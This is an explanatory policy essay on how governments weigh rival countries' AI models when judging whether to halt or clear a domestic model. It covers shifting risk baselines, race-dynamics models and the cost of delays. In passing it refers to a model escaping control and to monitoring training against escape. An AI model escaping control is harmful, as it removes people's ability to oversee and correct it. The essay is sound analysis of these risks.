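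The company must first produce evidence, and the regulations suggest sales receipts, contracts, advertisements, operating manuals and eyewitness reports of the item in use. The burden can then shift to the department. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the basis for the procedure, required the department to accept written claims backed by reasonable evidence unless reliable evidence, including intelligence, contradicted them. Congress replaced most of that Act in 2018 but kept the idea of a foreign availability assessment.

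Companies have rarely won. One did in 2015, when the department determined that China's own industry could already supply a type of chip-etching machine in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. The government has also neglected the question when nobody forced it to answer. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2002 and found that agencies had not done the analysis of foreign availability needed to justify their policy.

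Most of the test carries over well to AI. An open-weight model is plainly available in fact, and it can be copied without limit, although the hardware to run it is limited. Comparable quality would be harder to show. The regulations define it as similarity in the features that led to the control, so a company seeking relief for a model restricted because of its hacking ability would have to show that the Chinese model hacks about as well, and a high score in maths would not be enough.

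A positive determination also means only that the control no longer works, not that the item is harmless. Officials who found that China could make its own etching machines did not conclude that the machines had no military use. Even after such a finding, the President could keep the control on national security grounds, but would have to negotiate with the supplying countries to end the foreign supply, and could keep the control only for a limited time if those talks failed. Under the law, a rival's technology is therefore a reason to reconsider a restriction, but not to change the judgement of how dangerous the item is.

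### The diffusion rule's open-weight benchmark

In January 2025, President Biden's Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which applied a simpler comparison to AI. It placed the first export controls on model weights (a model's trained parameters). The controls covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. They exempted open-weight models and any closed model no more powerful than the best open-weight one.

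The exemption applied regardless of who had published the open-weight model, so if a Chinese company had released a stronger one, some American weights would have become free to export.

This avoids most of the problems with secret models, because anyone can download the model used for comparison. But the best open-weight model overall may not be the best at every dangerous skill. A closed model could be no more powerful in general but much better at hacking, and the exemption would still have let its weights go abroad. An evaluator borrowing the idea would do better to compare models on the skill that the threshold describes.

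The exemption never had any effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The department objected to the burden on companies and the damage to relations with other countries, not to the comparison with open-weight models.

### Relaxing a finding on a 70% guess

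Suppose an evaluator is 70% sure that a rival's open-weight model matches the domestic one. In the invented example used throughout, releasing the domestic model adds 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack if the rival's model is comparable, and 0.20 points if no comparable model exists. The limit is 0.10 points.

The evaluator might simply treat "probably" as "yes" and record 0.03. A more careful one would take the average:

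(0.7 × 0.03) + (0.3 × 0.20) = 0.081.

Both figures are below the limit, so both evaluators clear the model. The careful one would clear it at any certainty above about 59%. But there is a 30% chance that the model adds twice the risk the rule allows.

Including the benefit to defenders cuts the yearly chance in the same example by 0.05 points, whether or not the rival has a comparable model.

| Effect of release, in percentage points | Rival has it (70%) | Rival doesn't (30%) | Average |
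|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use the model | +0.03 | +0.20 | +0.081 |
| Defenders use the model | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.050 |
| Total | −0.02 | +0.15 | +0.031 |

Releasing the model will probably make the country slightly safer, but it raises the risk on average because a mistaken release does much more harm than a correct one does good. Release lowers the risk by 0.02 points if the rival has the capability and raises it by 0.15 points if not. On these numbers, the evaluator would have to be more than 88% sure that the rival has the capability before release reduced the risk on average.

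The answer depends on the numbers used. A halt also gives up sales and perhaps some of the national lead, and someone who valued those at more than 0.031 points of risk would release the model at 70%. Weighing those losses against the risk is part of deciding whether to halt.

A mistaken halt is also easier to correct than a mistaken release. A government can lift a halt as soon as it learns that the rival's model is comparable. It can also withdraw a closed model, as it did in June, but it can't undo attacks that have already happened or take back what rivals have learned by distillation. The government often won't have to guess for long about what the rival has. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. In the example, waiting a week would give up about one fifty-second of the 0.02-point yearly benefit.

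A figure like 70% can also be too high. It is the probability that the rival's model exists, that it matches the domestic model on the dangerous skill and that attackers can use it. Three independent claims that are each 89% likely have only about a 70% chance of all being true, so an evaluator who is fairly confident about each one may still be overconfident about the conclusion.

### Who gains from overstating the rival

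An American company that wants its model cleared and the Chinese company that made the supposed equivalent both gain if officials believe China has already caught up. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by July, according to CAISI, and it was planning a second listing in Shanghai. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

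People who want the government to spend money or restrict trade have a similar interest. The House committee's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, and a stronger rival makes that more urgent. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter chip controls, so its alarming account of GLM-5.3 also serves its interests. But CAISI and Irregular reached broadly similar conclusions about the model's hacking skill, so self-interest is a poor explanation for the result.

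Some people would rather understate a rival's abilities. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." In April 2026 a White House memorandum argued that models distilled from American ones only appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The administration has an obvious reason to prefer the older assessment, because it says its policies are keeping America ahead.

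These biases don't cancel out when a company asks an evaluator to relax a finding. The company will bring evidence that the Chinese model is strong, the Chinese developer will already have advertised the same thing, and neither company has a reason to look for weaknesses. The evaluator would have to look for them itself, with benchmarks chosen before it sees the results, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

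## Could any finding still stop a model if rivals count?

Critics say that race arguments can be used to excuse any model, wherever the rival stands. Three such arguments are common. One is that a country in the lead would waste its advantage by halting. Another is that a model adds no danger if attackers already have an equivalent one. The third is that a country already behind can't stop if it wants to catch up.

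| Where the rival is | "Keep the lead" | "Nothing is added" | "Catch up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Don't halt | A halt may prevent harm | Doesn't apply |
| Level | Doesn't apply | Don't halt | Doesn't apply |
| Ahead | Doesn't apply | Don't halt | Don't halt |

Every row has at least one "don't halt", so an official who can switch arguments as the race changes never has to stop a model. But no single argument gives "don't halt" in every row. An official who relied only on "nothing is added", for example, would have to consider a halt whenever the rival fell behind. Congress could hold officials to one argument by making them state, before the tests, what a rival would have to lack for them to order a halt.

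The charge that no finding could stop a model if rivals count is harder to answer if someone treats "keep the lead" and "catch up" as the same worry about relative position. That worry applies to a level race too, because a halt would put the country behind. An official who thought no danger could justify any loss of position would never halt a model. One who gave position limited weight would still halt a sufficiently dangerous model, unless they exaggerated how much position the country would lose.

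A model can still be stopped when rivals count, because worry about rivals can also cause a halt. It did so with Anthropic's models in June 2026, although that restriction lasted only 18 days.

### The case for halting in a race

A country with a clear lead can pause and stay ahead, as long as the pause is shorter than the lead. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is far ahead of its competitors relies on this. In September 2026 its chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among those who soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop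 the necessary tools. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made the "keep the lead" argument against slowing down.

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) recommend that evenly matched rivals race less. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles should run, but two runners who both start at the starting line should agree to cancel the race, because each has a serious chance of dying.

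This advice depends on an agreement, because a runner who stops while the other keeps going gets shot. The analogy therefore doesn't support a halt by one country alone. It also seems to imply that a leader should keep running, but a runner who is nine and a half miles ahead could stop briefly without losing the lead.

Goldstein and Salib allow for an exception. The leader has a reason to race harder if each step ahead is worth more than the last, for instance because better AI speeds up work on the next AI. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research makes this exception more pressing than it was in 2025. Amodei wants the law to deal with it directly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses five principles for legislation, including a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

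A halt is hardest to defend when the rival is ahead. It wouldn't keep the capability from attackers who can use the rival's model, and it would widen the rival's lead. But it could still prevent the domestic model from escaping control, since a rival's model hardly changes that risk. Countries that are behind may also choose to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of races to use risky technologies, concludes that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the country that is behind isn't very capable, that country holds off unless it catches up.

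But people who are behind seem to take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or choose Unsafe to move one and a half steps and earn more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

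Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. The most reliable predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move, with players more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

Fernández Domingos and Han found the results about position and imitation in exploratory analysis, after their preregistered hypotheses failed. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis but not in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, while a dangerous AI model puts other people at risk. Even so, players took more risks when they were behind and when their rival had skipped precautions, and an official who compares a country's models with a rival's will learn whether the country is in either position.

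### How accepted risk can double without a finding

Even if each decision to count rivals is reasonable, a series of them may not be. Suppose a government lets each new model raise the current yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by up to a tenth. The domestic model in the running example reaches that limit, raising the chance from 0.30% to 0.33%. The next model then starts from 0.33%, and so on.

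| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Added by this release, in points | Added since the start, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.330% | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.363% | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.399% | 0.036 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.439% | 0.040 | 0.139 |
| 6 | 0.531% | 0.048 | 0.231 |
| 8 | 0.643% | 0.058 | 0.343 |

After eight releases the chance has more than doubled, because 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. No release added more than 0.10 points, the limit used in the earlier example, so an evaluator who compared each model with the one before would not have found any of them dangerous. If the world's developers released such a model every six weeks, the eight releases would take less than a year.

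The table assumes that every model uses its full allowance and that defences don't improve. If defenders fix flaws faster than attackers find them, the real risk could fall. The rule is flawed because nobody applying it would notice whether this was happening.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth in risk if evaluators use existing models as the baseline. It particularly criticizes developers who justify a new open-weight model by comparing it with their own previous one.

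Setting the allowance in percentage points slows the growth in risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. With a fixed allowance of 0.03 percentage points per model, eight releases would raise the chance to 0.54% instead of 0.64%, but they still wouldn't produce a finding.

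Developers can also stay within a limit by taking smaller steps, as the blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out. A model that would add 21% breaks the 10% rule, but a developer could release a half-finished version first and the full one later, each adding 10%. The post also notes that the total depends on the number of developers. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month and reaches 3.3 times its starting level after a year.

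### Fixed baselines

The obvious remedy is to keep the baseline from moving. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

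A fixed baseline would produce a finding in the example above. Suppose the fourth model can do everything the first three can, and more, so that it could have caused the whole increase by itself. An evaluator who compared it with the starting point would measure an increase of 0.139 points, over the limit of 0.10, while one who compared it with the third model would measure only 0.040.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the gradual increase "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone. But the forum also has objections to a fixed baseline:

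- It could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards.
- Companies may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards.
- Threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

The first two objections are to halting a model, not to measuring its danger. A company can report how much danger its model would add to the world of 2023 and still argue that it should release the model because of competitors. The third is a better objection to the baseline. If hospitals have replaced their networks since 2023, a comparison with that year may be a poor measure of the danger to them now.

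Evaluators could address this by reporting two numbers, one relative to 2023 and one relative to today's models. They could also reset the fixed baseline on a published schedule and keep reporting the total increase since the first baseline, so that nobody could use a reset to hide an increase. Alaga and Chen recommend more modest steps. They want developers to say which baseline they use, be more open about what contributes to risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still listed shifting baselines as a problem that could let total risk rise undetected.

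### When each country cites the other

Two countries can each keep raising the risk they accept in response to the other. If the odd-numbered releases in the table are American and the even-numbered ones Chinese, and each country's evaluator compares its own country's models with the other's latest, neither evaluator ever has a reason to stop a release.

The loop is worse if evaluators count models that don't exist yet. Suppose an American evaluator expects a dangerous Chinese model by June, so in March it clears an equally dangerous American one. In June the Chinese evaluator clears the Chinese model because the American one is already on sale. The American forecast has come true, partly because the American evaluator acted on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the same problem among companies, each of which behaves recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

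Williams and colleagues warn that if developers judge risk by comparison with competitors, the least responsible one sets the standard for everyone, and a single defector could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once.

A comment on *marginal risk is bs* gives a more extreme example of how little each developer may appear to add. In it, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first one built has only a 10% chance of being safe. The total chance of disaster is about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two developers. An evaluator who assumed the other two would continue regardless would find that each developer adds 2.9 percentage points, and would clear all three under a 5-point limit. The comment was correcting the post, which had assumed a larger share for each developer, roughly the total risk divided by the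 number of developers.

### Racing to the Precipice

A well-known mathematical model explains why closeness is dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. It works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
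3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

A high µ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners.

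Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To win, the second team would have to reduce its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. That would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two options are equally good when

*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

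So the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions, the second team would cut corners to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety to 0.6 and reduces the chance of disaster to 40%. If the two best teams are tied, the winner takes no precautions.

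Now suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by only ε/µ, because random differences in capability matter more. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *s* × *e* × ε/µ. The team also loses ε/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, because it might have won anyway and is now less safe. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the gain and the loss are both ε/2 at full safety, so neither team has a reason to cut its safety.

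Here is the chance of disaster for three sets of numbers, calculated from the paper's formulas:

| Situation | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that giving teams more information could increase the danger. A team that learns a rival is close knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. In their model, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. But if teams already know their own, learning about the others' can reduce the danger, as in the last row. Adding more teams usually increases it.

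If the model is right, an evaluator who tells officials that China is close behind may make them less careful. Leaving the comparison out of the finding wouldn't prevent this if officials get the comparison separately before deciding whether to halt the AI system. A published finding about an American system could similarly make officials in Beijing less careful.

But the model leaves out a lot. Each team chooses its safety once and can't respond to what the others do. Teams can't make agreements, and no government can stop them. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and the winner takes everything. The danger it covers is an accident with a transformative AI, so it has little bearing on criminals misusing AI models that are already on sale.

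### Later work on what rivals know

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that when countries learn about each other's capabilities, the risk falls if they discover they are far apart, because they then compete less, but rises if they discover they are close. Races are usually more dangerous if a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning.

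Knowledge is more helpful when rivals can respond to each other over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In one equilibrium, the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.

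Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both do better by keeping pace with safety once that risk exceeds about 10% a year, which is the growth they give up. But this doesn't guarantee that they will, because at intermediate levels of risk each firm may race if it expects the other to. Racing is the only equilibrium at low levels of risk and isn't an equilibrium at high levels.

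Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) concludes that when the risk is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and that poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up.

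Knowing how far along a rival is can help if each side uses the knowledge to check that the other is holding back, but it can do harm if they use it only to win. American officials who compare their models with China's currently have little to offer in return, because the two countries have no agreement to slow down.

Findings also give information to rivals. When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws, competitors learned how advanced its research was. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger, which helps defenders but may make a rival speed up. In the model, the rival speeds up only if it can still catch up and the danger is a strong enough sign of the laboratory's progress. Laboratories with the most valuable leads stay silent more often.

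Even so, Ding found that a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if its only reward for giving them is preventing the accident, because it wouldn't publish a warning that it expected to do more harm than good. This doesn't necessarily apply to a government evaluator whose job is to publish findings, since it may have other reasons to publish them.

### Other ways to limit the race

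People who want to count rivals can reply that they don't have to accept every model. If every careful company followed OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than a less careful rival, they couldn't lower each other's standards step by step, though a careless company could still lower all of theirs. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a slightly weaker version, in which developers stay as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check, but that baseline could fall too.

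A cap on total risk would stop the drift. With a cap of 0.50%, the sixth release in the earlier table would exceed the cap, whichever country made it. But the country that released the fifth model would have used up the last of the allowed risk, and the other might not accept that. The two governments would have to agree on the cap and how to divide the risk it allows.

Somebody would also have to state the cap in a form outsiders can check, because a limit that only its author can interpret is easy to relax when a rival gets close. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it reviewed below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify.

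Another option is to count only models that a rival has already released. An evaluator then couldn't clear a model because of a forecast or a rumour about a secret Chinese project, which would break the loop between March and June. The two countries could still take turns, however. A released model can also become more dangerous later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open models with existing tools but warns that later modifications can weaken their safeguards. The baseline can therefore rise without any new model.

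People who want to count rivals can also reply that a finding is already meaningless if officials always ignore it. They are right to the extent that such a finding never halts a model.

But the record still matters, as it does with routine overrides. Rival-adjusted findings would record all eight releases in the table as below the threshold. Blind findings measured against the starting point would show the fourth model crossing the threshold and the later ones going further past it. Someone who read the blind findings could see the risk doubling and argue for a cap before it doubled again.

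### What a delay gives up

Testing is less damaging than a long halt, though people who make race arguments often treat the two alike. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post written before GPT-6 came out, tries to estimate the cost of testing. It puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit evaluators, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumes that a big company might spend $25 million on similar tests. It put the expected cost of training GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth. People at AI companies told its author that complexity and delay would bring the figure closer to 1%.

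The post estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years, and that safety laws might add 2% to training costs. America could then train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times. If the lead in time is proportional to the logarithm of the lead in computing power, America would lose about three to six days of its lead.

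The estimate looks too low for the most dangerous models. If American companies had to monitor all their training as heavily as OpenAI monitored its research in August 2026, using about 20% more computing power, the same calculation would give a loss of one to two months. That is a serious setback, but good monitoring might also keep a model from escaping or a spy from stealing it.

The United States has a shorter lead over China in finished models than in computing power. Most estimates put the lead in models at four to nine months. This table shows how much of that lead the United States would lose through delays of various lengths if all American progress stopped throughout each delay and China's continued.

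| Delay | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in one kind of training (2 weeks) | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 (18 days) | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| The longest early government access under the executive order (30 days) | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| Anthropic's delay to one large training run (6 weeks) | 34% | 23% | 15% |
| A halt of 6 months | 150% | 100% | 67% |

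These are worst cases, because none of the real delays stopped all progress. While the public waits for one model, its developer can usually keep working on the next. Lifland estimated that the six-week delay set progress back by only two or three days. But delays can add up. If every new model waited a month and the waits did hold up later work, a developer releasing four models a year would lose four months, which equals the lowest estimate of the lead over rivals.

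Other policies affect the lead much more than testing does. The blog post cites an estimate that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing large legal sales could reduce that to about twice as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate that Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. An official who rejects a month of testing because of China but would allow those chip sales probably isn't worried mainly about the lead.

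Careful testing may also bring commercial benefits that offset some of the delay. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and skilled staff, and that a company with high standards is better prepared for future regulation.

The blog post concedes that much stricter rules could one day slow American AI substantially, and that the threat from China would then be a relevant objection. A unilateral halt of six months or more would be strict enough to raise that objection. Officials could justify one only if the danger were serious enough to outweigh losing the lead, or if they had good reason to think China would stop too.
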